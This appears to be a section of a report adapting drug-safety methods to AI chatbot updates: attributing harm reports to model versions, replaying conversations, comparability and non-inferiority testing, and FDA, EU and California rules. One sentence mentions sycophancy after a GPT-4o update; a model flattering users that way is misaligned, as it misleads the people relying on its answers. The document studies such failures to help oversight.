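*Vigi4Eudra-score* (Christ, Dubrall and colleagues, 2026) lists the only four things that a spontaneous report to the EU's drug reaction database, EudraVigilance, must contain: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The paper also adapts a score for how complete a report is. The score starts at 1 and falls with each missing item, by 50% for the time to onset, by 30% for each of four items such as the patient's age, and by 10% for each of five others such as the dose. A report missing only the time to onset and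 the dose would score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The average scores in four sets of reports ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. However, neither the drug's brand nor its batch counts towards the score, so a report could score 1 without either.

An AI harm report needs the same information about the person and the harm, plus a record of the system's configuration. The table shows what that record might contain for the man's complaint.

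| Field | Example entry | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the reply | 14 October 2026, 21:07 UTC | App developer, model provider |
| Surface (where the user reached the model) | Phone app, through Anthropic's API | App developer |
| Requested model | claude-fable-5 | App developer, model provider |
| Returned model | claude-opus-4-8 | App developer, model provider |
| Route | Declined as "general_harms", then fallback | Model provider; app developer if it saved the full response |
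| System prompt version | Version 41, in use from 2 to 20 October | App developer |
| Classifier version | Not available | Model provider |
| Tools and settings | Web search available but not used | App developer |
| Memory | One stored note about the user's job | App developer |
| Transcript reference | Message number from the response | App developer, model provider |

The classifier entry is empty because Anthropic's documented response includes a refusal's category but not the classifier's version number. Anthropic could add an identifier without revealing how the classifier works. Similarly, a developer can number its system prompts, store the old versions privately, and put only the number in the report.

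Each field also needs to allow "unknown". If the app's developer knows only which model was requested, copying that name into the returned-model field would hide the fact that the returned model is unknown.

The record refers to the transcript without including it because conversations can contain medical details and information about other people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies may keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and health data has extra protection. A safety team could store the record in its main database and let only a few investigators open the transcript. Version numbers alone are less sensitive, so a company may be able to keep them after deleting the conversation.

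Time limits on stored records can prevent an investigation even when every company cooperates. WinBuzzer reported in June 2026 that Anthropic requires requests to Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days for safety monitoring. If Anthropic deletes them when that period ends, the man's request from 14 October would be gone after 13 November, ten days after he complained. The safety team should ask the companies to preserve their records as soon as a serious complaint arrives, before it decides whether the complaint is credible. A button in the app that saves the record when a user reports a reply would avoid much of this delay, but it would not help someone who realises weeks later that the advice was harmful.

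### What happens when reports go to the wrong version

Suppose two versions have the same amount of use, and version A causes 30 harmful events while version B causes 10. The true ratio is 3. Now suppose investigators assign 30% of the reports on each version to the other one:

Reports assigned to A: (0.7 × 30) + (0.3 × 10) = 24

Reports assigned to B: (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 30) = 16

The observed ratio is 24/16, or 1.5. All 40 reports are still there, but the gap between the versions has shrunk from 20 reports to 8. If the true ratio is R and the share of misassigned reports is e, the observed ratio is:

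[(1 − e)R + e] / [(1 − e) + eR]

If the true ratio is 3, an error rate of 10% reduces the observed ratio to 2.33, and a rate of 20% reduces it to 1.86. At 50%, the observed ratio is 1 and the versions look equally safe.

Assigning reports to the wrong version also weakens the evidence. If the two versions were equally harmful, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 only about 0.2% of the time, but one at least as uneven as 24 to 16 about 27% of the time. With 30% of reports assigned to the wrong version, the team would need about 250 reports to match the evidence from 40 correctly assigned ones. Few versions stay in use long enough to collect six times as many reports.

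If the team knows the error rate, it can correct the estimate. It could take a sample of reports with complete logs, assign them to versions using only what the users remembered, and count the mistakes. With an error of 30% in both directions, the corrected count for version A is:

[(0.7 × 24) − (0.3 × 16)] / (1 − 2 × 0.3) = 30

This restores the ratio of 3, but the estimate remains less precise than one from 40 correct reports.

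Attribution errors can do more damage when they all run in one direction. Suppose 30 reports concern the older version, A, and 10 concern the newer version, B. If 60% of A's reports do not identify a version and investigators assign those to B, A is left with 12 reports and B has 28. The safer version then appears more than twice as harmful.

It is usually better to leave reports without an identifier in an "unknown" group. If 60% of the reports on both versions lacked one, the remaining counts would be 12 and 4, which still gives a ratio of 3, though from fewer reports. The ratio stays the same only if reports on both versions are equally likely to lack an identifier. Reports on A might lack one more often because the app began saving model names only after B's release.

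Analysts should also count usage by the model that answered. If Fable 5 declines 5% of an app's requests and Opus 4.8 answers them, those replies belong in Opus 4.8's total. An analyst who assigns the harm reports to Opus 4.8 but counts usage by requested model will make Opus 4.8 look more dangerous than it is.

### Causation and replayed conversations

Identifying Opus 4.8 does not establish that its reply caused the man's injury. To judge whether a drug caused a reaction, a drug safety assessor looks at whether the reaction began a plausible time after the treatment, and whether another illness or drug could explain it. The assessor also considers whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and whether it returned if the patient took the drug again.

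These judgements take time, and many reports never get one. Assessors do not routinely judge causation for every report in EudraVigilance, according to *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided*. The study had 233,516 German reports, too many to assess individually, so it used a random sample that assessors had already judged for another project. Missing information makes causation harder to judge. In earlier research by Christ and colleagues, reports with at least a possible causal link were more complete than those that assessors could not judge.

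To link the man's injury to the model, the investigator has to establish that the model gave the advice, that he read and followed it, that the mixture produced toxic fumes, and that the fumes injured him. Hospital records and the labels on the bottles could confirm the last two steps. If he called an ambulance half an hour after the reply, the timing would also fit. But he may already have decided to mix the products, or read the same advice on a website. In a case of suicidal thoughts, it would also be uncertain what caused the harm.

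Replaying the conversation helps with the first step, but is possible only if the provider has kept the old snapshot. The investigator sends that snapshot the same messages, with the same system prompt, stored memory and settings. The request has to go directly to Opus 4.8, since a revised classifier might now let Fable 5 answer. If the original reply relied on a web search, the investigator also needs the saved search results, because the pages may have changed.

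Replies vary, so the investigator needs to replay the conversation many times. If 12 of 100 replays produce the dangerous advice, the rate for this configuration is about 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 20%, and the man's account is believable even if the original transcript is gone. If none of the 100 replays produces it, the rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, so the failure to reproduce the advice would not show that he had invented it.

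The investigator can also change one part at a time. If dangerous replies fall from 12% to 1% when only the system prompt is changed to the 20 October version, the new prompt is very likely the reason. The app's developer can act on that result without knowing whether the man's account is true.

But the replay repeats only the model's part of the incident. It cannot show whether the man believed the reply, or what he would have done after a better one. To estimate how many injuries such replies cause, investigators must compare similar people who received different advice, and they need a reliable record of which configuration produced each person's advice.

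## Testing whether old safety evidence still holds after an update

Suppose a safety team has counted injuries among a chatbot's users for 98 days when the provider replaces the model. The team should continue the count if the new version carries the same risks and restart it if not. It needs to find out which applies, preferably before millions of people have used the new version.

Manufacturers of biologics have the same problem whenever they change how they make a medicine. They can't repeat years of trials each time, so they carry out a comparability exercise, a series of tests to show that the product is still similar enough for the earlier safety evidence to apply.

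### How a comparability exercise works

Living cells make the protein in a biologic, so a new growth medium or purification step can alter the protein's shape, the sugars attached to it or the impurities that remain. Mysler, Pineda and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical and regulatory perspectives on biosimilar therapies and intended copies of biologics*, trace the comparability exercise to guidance that the FDA published in 1996. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes technical standards for drug regulators, later included it in a guideline called Q5E. In outline, the manufacturer takes five steps:

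1. List the quality attributes, which are measurable properties that could affect safety or effectiveness.
2. Rank them by the risk to patients if they changed.
3. Set an acceptable range for each attribute before testing the new product.
4. Compare batches from before and after the change.
5. Add animal or clinical studies only if doubt remains.

The evidence that World Health Organization guidelines require also depends on the size of the change, according to *Quality changes to approved biotherapeutic product* (Hamel and Kang, 2019). Manufacturers need not report moving routine tests to another facility on an approved site, but switching to an unrelated cell line would probably require an application for a new licence.

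The two products need only be highly similar, because no manufacturer can make identical batches of a biologic. *Biosimilars 101* warns that laboratory methods cannot characterise every difference. It describes a proposed biosimilar of interferon, a hepatitis C treatment. The developer claimed that laboratory tests had shown it to be similar to the original, but European assessors found different impurities and considered the data inconclusive. In clinical trials, patients taking the two products relapsed at different rates. The EMA refused approval in 2006.

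### A worked case: CMAB007

CMAB007 is a biosimilar of omalizumab (Xolair), an antibody that treats allergic asthma and hives by binding to immunoglobulin E (IgE). After China approved it in 2023, its manufacturer changed the growth medium and a purification step, which increased the yield fivefold. *A Three-Arm, Tiered Comparability Strategy Bridging Post-Approval Process Changes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares nine batches of the new CMAB007 with 28 of the old and 14 of Xolair, sorting their attributes into three tiers.

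| Risk to patients | Examples | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| High | Biological activity, IgE binding activity | Within 1.5 standard deviations of the comparison product's mean |
| Medium | Attached sugars, main impurities | Within 3 standard deviations of that mean |
| Low | Amino-acid sequence, folded shape | Matches the expected structure or has a similar profile |

If results are normally distributed, about 87% of batches from an unchanged process would fall within the narrower range and 99.7% within the wider one. The ranges are based on how much the comparison product already varied, not on how much variation would harm a patient, so a less consistent product would produce wider ranges.

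The new batches met every criterion but were not identical to the others. For example, they had slightly more of one type of sugar chain than Xolair, but the amount was within the old CMAB007's range. Wang and colleagues considered the difference harmless because omalizumab's effect doesn't depend on that part of the molecule. They also exposed the products to heat and light, and the new CMAB007 broke down more slowly than the old.

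They then ran a clinical study in which 114 healthy men received a single dose of either the new CMAB007 or Xolair. Total blood exposure to the new CMAB007 was 99.8% of that to Xolair, with a 90% confidence interval of 91.5% to 108.9%, inside the required range of 80% to 125%. They compared it with Xolair rather than the old CMAB007 to guard against "biological drift", in which small changes gradually move a product away from the original.

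The study is weak evidence about rare harms. None of the 57 men who took the new CMAB007 had a serious adverse event, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be about 5%. The manufacturer ran the study and included no women and no patients with asthma or hives. The main evidence that CMAB007 causes no new rare harm is therefore the laboratory comparison.

### Eprex: a harmful change that took years to explain

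Eprex is a brand of epoetin alfa, a manufactured form of the hormone that makes bone marrow produce red blood cells. It treats anaemia in people with chronic kidney disease. In 1998, its manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, changed the formulation in most countries outside the United States. The company replaced human serum albumin, a blood protein that kept the drug stable, with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like additive. It wanted to remove a theoretical risk that the albumin could transmit an infection.

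Some patients then developed antibodies that blocked both the drug and their natural hormone. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red blood cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia. *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy* (2004) reports three antibody-related cases among epoetin patients between 1988 and 1998. Between 1998 and 2000 there were 13 in France alone, 12 of them in people who had taken Eprex. By June 2004, Johnson & Johnson had received reports of 206 cases that investigators attributed to Eprex (Boven, Stryker and colleagues, 2005, *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*).

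European authorities ruled out injecting Eprex under the skin of kidney patients in December 2002, more than four years after cases began to rise. The delay was partly because patients had used Eprex for an average of nine months before diagnosis. The condition was also rare, and even in the worst years the affected syringes caused fewer than five cases per 10,000 patient-years. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 6,500 patient-years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

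Finding the cause was also difficult. Investigators found nothing irregular in the manufacturing process or the finished product that could explain the cases. Then an experimental chemical analysis showed unexpected compounds in some syringes. Polysorbate 80 had drawn them out of the syringes' uncoated rubber stoppers. In mice, these compounds strengthened the immune response to another protein.

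Boven and colleagues compared the forms of Eprex that kidney patients had injected under the skin from 2001 to 2003.

| Form of Eprex | Cases | Patient-years | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate, syringe with uncoated stopper | 142 | 308,232 | 4.61 |
| Polysorbate, syringe with coated stopper | 1 | 38,608 | 0.26 |
| Polysorbate, vial | 1 | 27,794 | 0.36 |
| Albumin, any container | 2 | 42,305 | 0.47 |

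*Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* also describes a competing explanation. Without albumin, epoetin may have been less stable and formed clumps, especially when warm, and the clumps may have triggered an immune response. The table is evidence against instability as the only cause. People who used epoetin with polysorbate but without an uncoated syringe stopper had two cases in 66,402 patient-years. At the rate in the first row, they would have had about 31.

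However, the comparison has weaknesses. Coated stoppers only became available in 2001, so some of their users may not yet have had time to develop the condition. Storage also improved during the investigation, and because heat increased leaching too, its effects don't help distinguish the two explanations. Johnson & Johnson funded the study and had an interest in blaming a cause it had already fixed. It completed the change to coated stoppers in 2003, but *Increase in antibody-mediated Pure Red Cell Aplasia (PRCA) cases with subcutaneous administration* (2013), from Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, reports another unexpected rise in cases among Eprex users in 2012 and 2013. Uncoated stoppers are unlikely to explain those cases. They were probably the main cause of the first outbreak, but not the only possible cause of the condition.

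The stoppers had been in use since 1994, and other epoetin products contained polysorbates without any sign of leaching. The danger probably came from combining the stoppers with polysorbates, so tests of the protein alone would not have revealed it. The Eprex case predates Q5E, which ICH adopted in 2004, but a manufacturer that follows that guideline still has to know which attributes to measure.

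### The same steps for a model update

A safety team could adapt each step to a chatbot:

| Step | CMAB007 | Chatbot update |
|---|---|---|
| List what matters | IgE binding, sugars, impurities | Rates of specific failures, such as missing signs of suicidal intent or giving dangerous chemical advice |
| Rank by risk | Three tiers | Severity of the harm and number of people exposed |
| Set limits in advance | 1.5 or 3 standard deviations | Largest acceptable increase in each failure rate |
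| Compare | New batches with old ones and Xolair | Replies from the new version with those from the old version and a fixed reference version |
| Study people if doubt remains | 114 healthy men | Release to a small share of users, with close monitoring |

The team should test the complete configuration, because harm can come from a combination of parts, as it probably did with Eprex. A new snapshot that answers safely with the old system prompt might answer dangerously with a new one.

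Some failures will be missing from the list, as sycophancy was when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. After such an incident, the team can at least add a test for the failure before the next update.

The limits also need a different basis from CMAB007's. If an old model's failure rate varied widely from one test to the next, a limit of three standard deviations would allow a large increase in dangerous replies. For a chatbot, the team should decide how much extra harm is acceptable and set the limit from that.

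### Non-inferiority tests

Two versions will rarely have exactly the same failure rate in a test. In a non-inferiority test, the team chooses a margin, the largest increase in the failure rate that it will accept. It then assumes that the true increase is at least that large until the data rule this out. The new version passes only if the upper confidence limit for the increase is below the margin.

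Suppose the old version gives a dangerous reply to 1% of prompts about mixing cleaning products, and the team chooses a margin that allows an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points. A new version could then fail almost 1.5% of the time and still be acceptable. That would mean up to 5,000 more dangerous replies in a million such conversations, so choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm as well as statistics.

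If both versions have the same true failure rate p and the margin is d, the number of prompts needed for each version is:

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² / d²

The two constants correspond to a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power. For a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, n is about 4,900. Halving the margin would quadruple n.

Suppose the old version fails on 49 of 4,900 prompts and the new one on 60. The increase of 0.22 percentage points would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test. But the new version does not pass, because the upper confidence limit on the increase is 0.57 points, which is above the margin. The team has too little evidence to treat the versions as equally safe, though it hasn't shown that the new one is worse. With 56 failures, the limit would be 0.49 points and the new version would pass.

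The prompts must be independent. If the team wrote 49 variations on each of 100 scenarios, the 4,900 prompts would provide much less information than 4,900 independent ones, because a model that fails one variation is more likely to fail the others. With a correlation of 0.1 between results on variations of the same scenario, they would provide only as much information as about 845 independent prompts (4,900 / (1 + 48 × 0.1)).

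Scoring errors increase the number of prompts needed. Reading 9,800 replies by hand would take a long time, so the team might use another language model to grade them. Suppose the grader recognises 90% of dangerous replies but also marks 2% of safe ones as dangerous. The old version's apparent failure rate would be 2.9%, and a true increase of 0.5 points would appear as 0.44 points. The team would then need about 17,900 prompts per version. If the new model's writing style also changed the grader's error rates, a larger sample would not correct the resulting bias.

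Testing for rare failures can take an impractical number of prompts. If the old version fails once in 10,000 prompts and the margin is half that rate, the team needs about 495,000 prompts per version. It could use harder prompts instead, much as CMAB007's manufacturer used heat and light to speed up degradation. If those prompts raised the failure rate to 10% and the margin were five percentage points, about 450 prompts per version would be enough. But the team would have to assume that a version that holds up on harder prompts also holds up in ordinary conversations.

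Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If half of each version's failures were on prompts that the other version also failed, about 2,500 shared prompts would be enough in the 1% example.

### Acceptance gates

An acceptance gate is a rule for deciding whether an update may replace the current model. A common rule is to release the update unless a test shows it is worse. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) show that this rule can fail badly in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*.

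One simulation covered 32 slices, which are separate categories of use such as topics or groups of customers. The simulated update improved 31 slices but lowered the average score in the other by 0.022, slightly more than the permitted 0.020. With 512 examples per slice, a gate that blocked updates only for statistically significant harm released this one in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority gate released it in 2.6%.

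The first gate did so badly partly because it had to correct for running 32 tests. The correction limits false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of harm in each slice, which makes real harm easier to miss. A non-inferiority gate needs no such correction when it tests a single update, because the update must pass in every slice. The simulated update was only just over the limit, so the first gate would catch larger losses more often.

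Requiring a pass in every slice makes safe updates harder to approve. If a team tests ten harms with 80% power each, and the results are independent, a version that is as safe as its predecessor has an 11% chance of passing all ten. In the 1% example, raising that chance to 80% would require about 10,600 prompts per harm for each version, instead of 4,900.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a developer who tries many candidate models and releases any that passes. With 100 harmful candidates, the developer released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates reduced that rate to 3.0%. A developer can also choose one candidate using one set of data and test it once on another. If the candidate fails, the developer keeps the current model and needs new data for the next attempt.

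No useful update to a real model has yet passed the non-inferiority gate. When Zhang and colleagues tried a version of it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, it rejected every update, including some with higher average accuracy than the current model. They had only 35 to 37 test images for each digit, too few to rule out a loss larger than the margin. They did not test language models.

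*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) addresses a related problem. Developers often try many changes and accept the one with the highest score on a validation set, but part of that score is luck. BRIDGE divides the data into three parts, chooses the best change using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this so that each part is used once for testing. It resamples the combined results 20,000 times and accepts the change only if the fifth percentile of the estimated gain is above 0.5 percentage points.

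Sunaryono then checked the accepted changes on data that neither step had used. On 11 new datasets, 19.1% of the changes accepted under the simple rule of taking any improvement in validation score brought no real gain, compared with 1.1% of those BRIDGE accepted. On 12 tasks using past clinical data, the figures were 20.0% and 0%. Such failures were most common among small improvements. When the validation gain was half a point or less, 38% to 64% of the changes accepted by the simple rule brought no real gain.

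BRIDGE requires a measurable improvement, so it is not a non-inferiority test. Applied to a safety score, it would reject an update that made a chatbot faster but left its safety unchanged. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that used conventional classifiers on tabular data. The lesson for chatbots is that a developer should not choose a model on its safety score and then cite the same score as proof that it is safe.

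*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a way to reduce the human review such tests need. If the old and new classifiers give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so a reviewer needs to check only the cases where they disagree. If they disagree on 0.3% of messages, the new classifier's error rate can be at most 0.3 percentage points higher than the old one's. In replayed tests, 56% of harmless updates passed without any human review. Where review was necessary, it took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for a method that labelled cases at random.

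This approach suits the safety classifiers around a chatbot, which either block a message or let it through. The team would have to measure disagreement separately for each type of harm. If 0.1% of messages mention suicide, a new classifier could decide every one of them differently and still disagree with the old one on less than 0.3% of traffic. The approach does not cover the chatbot's replies, because two versions rarely produce the same words and someone must judge whether the difference matters.

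### Where the comparison with biologics breaks down

Comparability exercises depend on knowing how measurable attributes affect patients. In *Analytical similarity as the primary determinant of monoclonal antibody development*, Niazi (2026) argues that this is now understood well enough for many antibodies, including omalizumab, to make large comparative trials unnecessary. These antibodies share a common structure, and laboratory tests can be more sensitive to differences than trials in varied groups of patients. This is one author's interpretation, and Niazi acknowledges that some regulatory scientists still consider such trials an essential safeguard.

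Even among biologics, some attributes predict outcomes more reliably than others. Niazi notes that small differences in the sugars attached to epoetins can affect how the body responds. *Biosimilars 101* reports that two patients in a trial of HX575, a biosimilar of epoetin alfa, developed neutralising antibodies and the trial ended early. Some of the paper's authors worked for Amgen, which sold a competing epoetin, but the case still supports the view that some products need clinical evidence.

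Language models are harder to compare than epoetins. A manufacturer can check that a protein has the same amino-acid sequence as before, but comparing two sets of weights does not show which behaviours have changed. Developers also lack an established list of test results with known links to injuries. A version that fails 1% of self-harm prompts is probably safer than one that fails 2%, but nobody can reliably estimate from that difference how many fewer people would be harmed.

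The purpose of the change often differs too. CMAB007's manufacturer wanted more of the same product, whereas AI companies usually update a model to make it behave differently. If an update lets a model browse the web and make purchases for the user, the old version's record contains no evidence about harmful purchases.

Given these objections, a team can't claim that a new model is as safe as the old one in general, but it may still be able to justify that claim for individual harms. If an update makes a model better at programming but doesn't change how it responds to suicidal users, the team could keep its evidence on self-harm and collect new evidence on cybersecurity. In a sequential test such as MaxSPRT, it would continue the count for self-harm and restart the count for cyberattacks. Other statistical methods give the older evidence partial weight. The law may require new evidence whichever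 method the team uses.

This works only if the test predicts real harm. A team could check whether past versions that failed more prompts also had more injuries per user-year. That would require injury reports and usage data for each version, and enough versions to show a pattern. Until then, a pass is better evidence of safety from harms that follow directly from a single reply, such as poisoning, than from harms that build up over months of conversation.

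### Small losses that add up

A non-inferiority test allows a small loss, and these losses can add up to a large one over a series of updates. Sunaryono calls this "bio-creep".

Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts and each update adds 0.1 percentage points to that rate. If each update is compared with its predecessor and allowed a margin of 0.5 points, all of them would pass a large enough test. After ten updates, or about 20 months at one release every 60 days, the failure rate would be 2%. If each update used almost the whole margin, the rate would be nearly 6%.

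The team can prevent this by also comparing every update with a fixed reference version. In the example, the fifth update would have a failure rate of 1.5%, exactly 0.5 points above the original. It would pass a test against the original only about 5% of the time, and later updates would pass even less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting a budget for the total loss across updates instead. With a budget of 0.5 points, an update that used 0.2 would leave 0.3 for later ones.

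The risk of wrongly passing an update also accumulates. If ten updates were all just beyond the margin and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 40%. To keep the total below 5%, the team could allow an error rate of 0.5% per test, but it would then need about 9,250 prompts per version instead of 4,900.

The most useful older version to compare an update against is one with a long record of real use, because that record is the evidence the team wants to carry forward. The provider has to keep that version's weights and the rest of its configuration so that it can still be run. Outsiders should collect a large set of its replies before the provider retires it. After that, they can score those replies again but cannot ask the old model new questions.

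The reference also needs updating when safety improves. Suppose the original version fails on 1% of prompts, a later one on 0.4%, and the next on 1% again. The newest version fails as often as the original, but its failure rate is 0.6 points higher than its predecessor's, which is more than the margin. The team would see that increase only if it tested each update against both the previous version and the reference.

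## When rules require new evidence for a changed model

An update can pass a company's own non-inferiority tests and still need a regulator's approval. It can also fail those tests without breaking any law. To find out whether an update triggers a legal duty, a safety team can work through five questions:

1. Which parts of the configuration changed?
2. Which rules cover the product? In the United States, a chatbot sold to treat depression is a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot is not.
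3. Did the company develop the model, or is it building on someone else's?
4. Did a regulator or assessor accept this change in advance?
5. If not, is the change large enough under the rule's own test, and must the new evidence be ready before release?

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Many US medical devices reach the market through a 510(k), an application showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. An FDA regulation requires the manufacturer of such a device to file a new 510(k) before making a major change to its intended use or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device".

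A manufacturer that retrains its software several times a year could therefore need to submit several applications a year. It can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, changes that follow the plan need no further application. The FDA explained in a January 2025 webinar that this exemption comes from section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and applies to all types of device.

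The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency issued it on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The guidance is not binding, but the statute behind it is. The December 2024 edition describes the same three parts of a plan in detail.

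The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. It also includes how often updates are expected and whether they will be automatic. Some plans allow different changes at different hospitals, so two hospitals could be using different versions under one product name.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass criteria fixed beforehand, and deliver the update. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change. In slides titled *FDA Perspective*, Guerrieri (2025) says the assessment should also cover the combined effect of all the changes.

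Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA generally also expects the medical conditions and patients to stay the same. It recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "improve the model" would be too vague.

The law also limits how far a series of planned changes can shift the standard for later devices. If a new device relies on an older one that has a plan for changes, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version of the older one authorised before any changes under that plan. This resembles testing against a fixed reference version. A changed version can become the basis for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

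### Working an update through the plan

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that finds wrist fractures on X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new brands of X-ray machine. Under the protocol, the share of fractures the software finds must have a lower 95% confidence limit of at least 90% overall and at least 85% in children.

The retrained version finds 564 of 600 fractures, or 94%, with a lower limit of about 92%. But the test set includes only 100 fractures in children. The software finds 88 of them, with a lower limit of about 80%. The update therefore fails, even though 88% is above the required figure. If 88% is the true rate, the manufacturer would have needed roughly 500 fractures in children to pass.

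The manufacturer may keep the old version, because not making a planned change does not violate the plan. If it released the update anyway, or lowered the limit after seeing the result, it would deviate from the plan. The device would then generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. The table compares this update with three others.

| Proposed change | Does the plan allow it? | What the manufacturer does |
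|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new machines' images, all tests passed | Yes | Records the tests, updates the labelling and releases it |
| The same retraining, test in children failed | No | Keeps the old version, or probably needs a new application |
| Finding ankle fractures as well | No | Probably needs a new application |
| Fixing a display fault with no significant effect on safety | No, but it doesn't need to | Records the reasoning and releases it |

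The FDA recommends that labelling describe the changes already made, for example in a version history, which would help investigators match harm reports to versions. But public documents may not contain everything outsiders need. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites audits that found technical details missing from manufacturers' submissions.

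### Devices built on another company's model

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that treats depression and runs on another developer's model, which it reaches through an alias. If the developer points the alias to a new snapshot, the device changes too.

The plan is unlikely to cover this change. The FDA considers a change consistent with a plan only if the plan specified it and the manufacturer followed the protocol. Here the manufacturer could not test the new model before patients used it. The manufacturer would still be responsible for the device, so it would probably have to assess the change immediately and might have to take the chatbot offline.

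Using a fixed snapshot prevents that only until the snapshot is retired. Anthropic's recent retirement notices gave 60 to 62 days' warning, while the FDA's target for reviewing a 510(k) is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. A manufacturer that needed a new clearance and started the process on the day of the notice would probably lose the old model before receiving clearance.

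The manufacturer could try to include the replacement in its plan, but the next model often doesn't exist when it writes the plan. In her slides on generative AI for mental health, Guerrieri lists questions to consider, including how specific such plans can be, what limits automatic updates need, and how users would learn of the updates.

A safer arrangement is a contract that guarantees access to the old snapshot until the manufacturer has finished testing and received any clearance it needs. The manufacturer could also run an open-weight model on its own servers. Some hosting services offer similar control. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, one of the seven hosts they studied, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from the files, so someone who records the hash can later check that the files are identical.

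### EU rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in certain medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

Article 3(23) defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. An unplanned change that affects neither would not qualify.

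Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation. This looks like the FDA's plan, but *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) notes that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent procedure. It adds that makers of medical devices must comply with both the AI Act and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation.

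The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Once they do, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system will become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and most suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A manufacturer could use that agreement to demand notice of model changes, although the Act does not set a notice period.

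### EU rules for general-purpose models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain when a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new one. Their indicative test is whether the modification used "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

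If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that fine-tuned it with 10²² operations would be a thousand times below the threshold, even if it trained the model to give dangerous medical advice. The researchers Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg object that some techniques alter behaviour substantially with very little compute, according to a survey of adaptation methods by Afdideh and colleagues. One such technique is knowledge editing, which changes particular facts stored in a model.

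This test does not apply to the original developer's own updates. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its main training run, and the developer's later updates are part of that same lifecycle. The developer must keep its documentation up to date, but a retrained snapshot does not automatically count as a new model.

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can choose to sign, sets out more detailed commitments for the most capable models. It covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers those risks acceptable.

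The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computation per answer. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

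A signatory can rely partly on evidence from an earlier model if the new one is "similarly safe or safer". The new model must not score higher than the earlier one by more than a negligible margin on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, and know of no other difference that would be likely to increase it. The signatory can then skip some requirements, including outside evaluation of that risk. This is close to a comparability exercise, with the earlier model as the reference.

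### California's law on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

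The report must give the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires these large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

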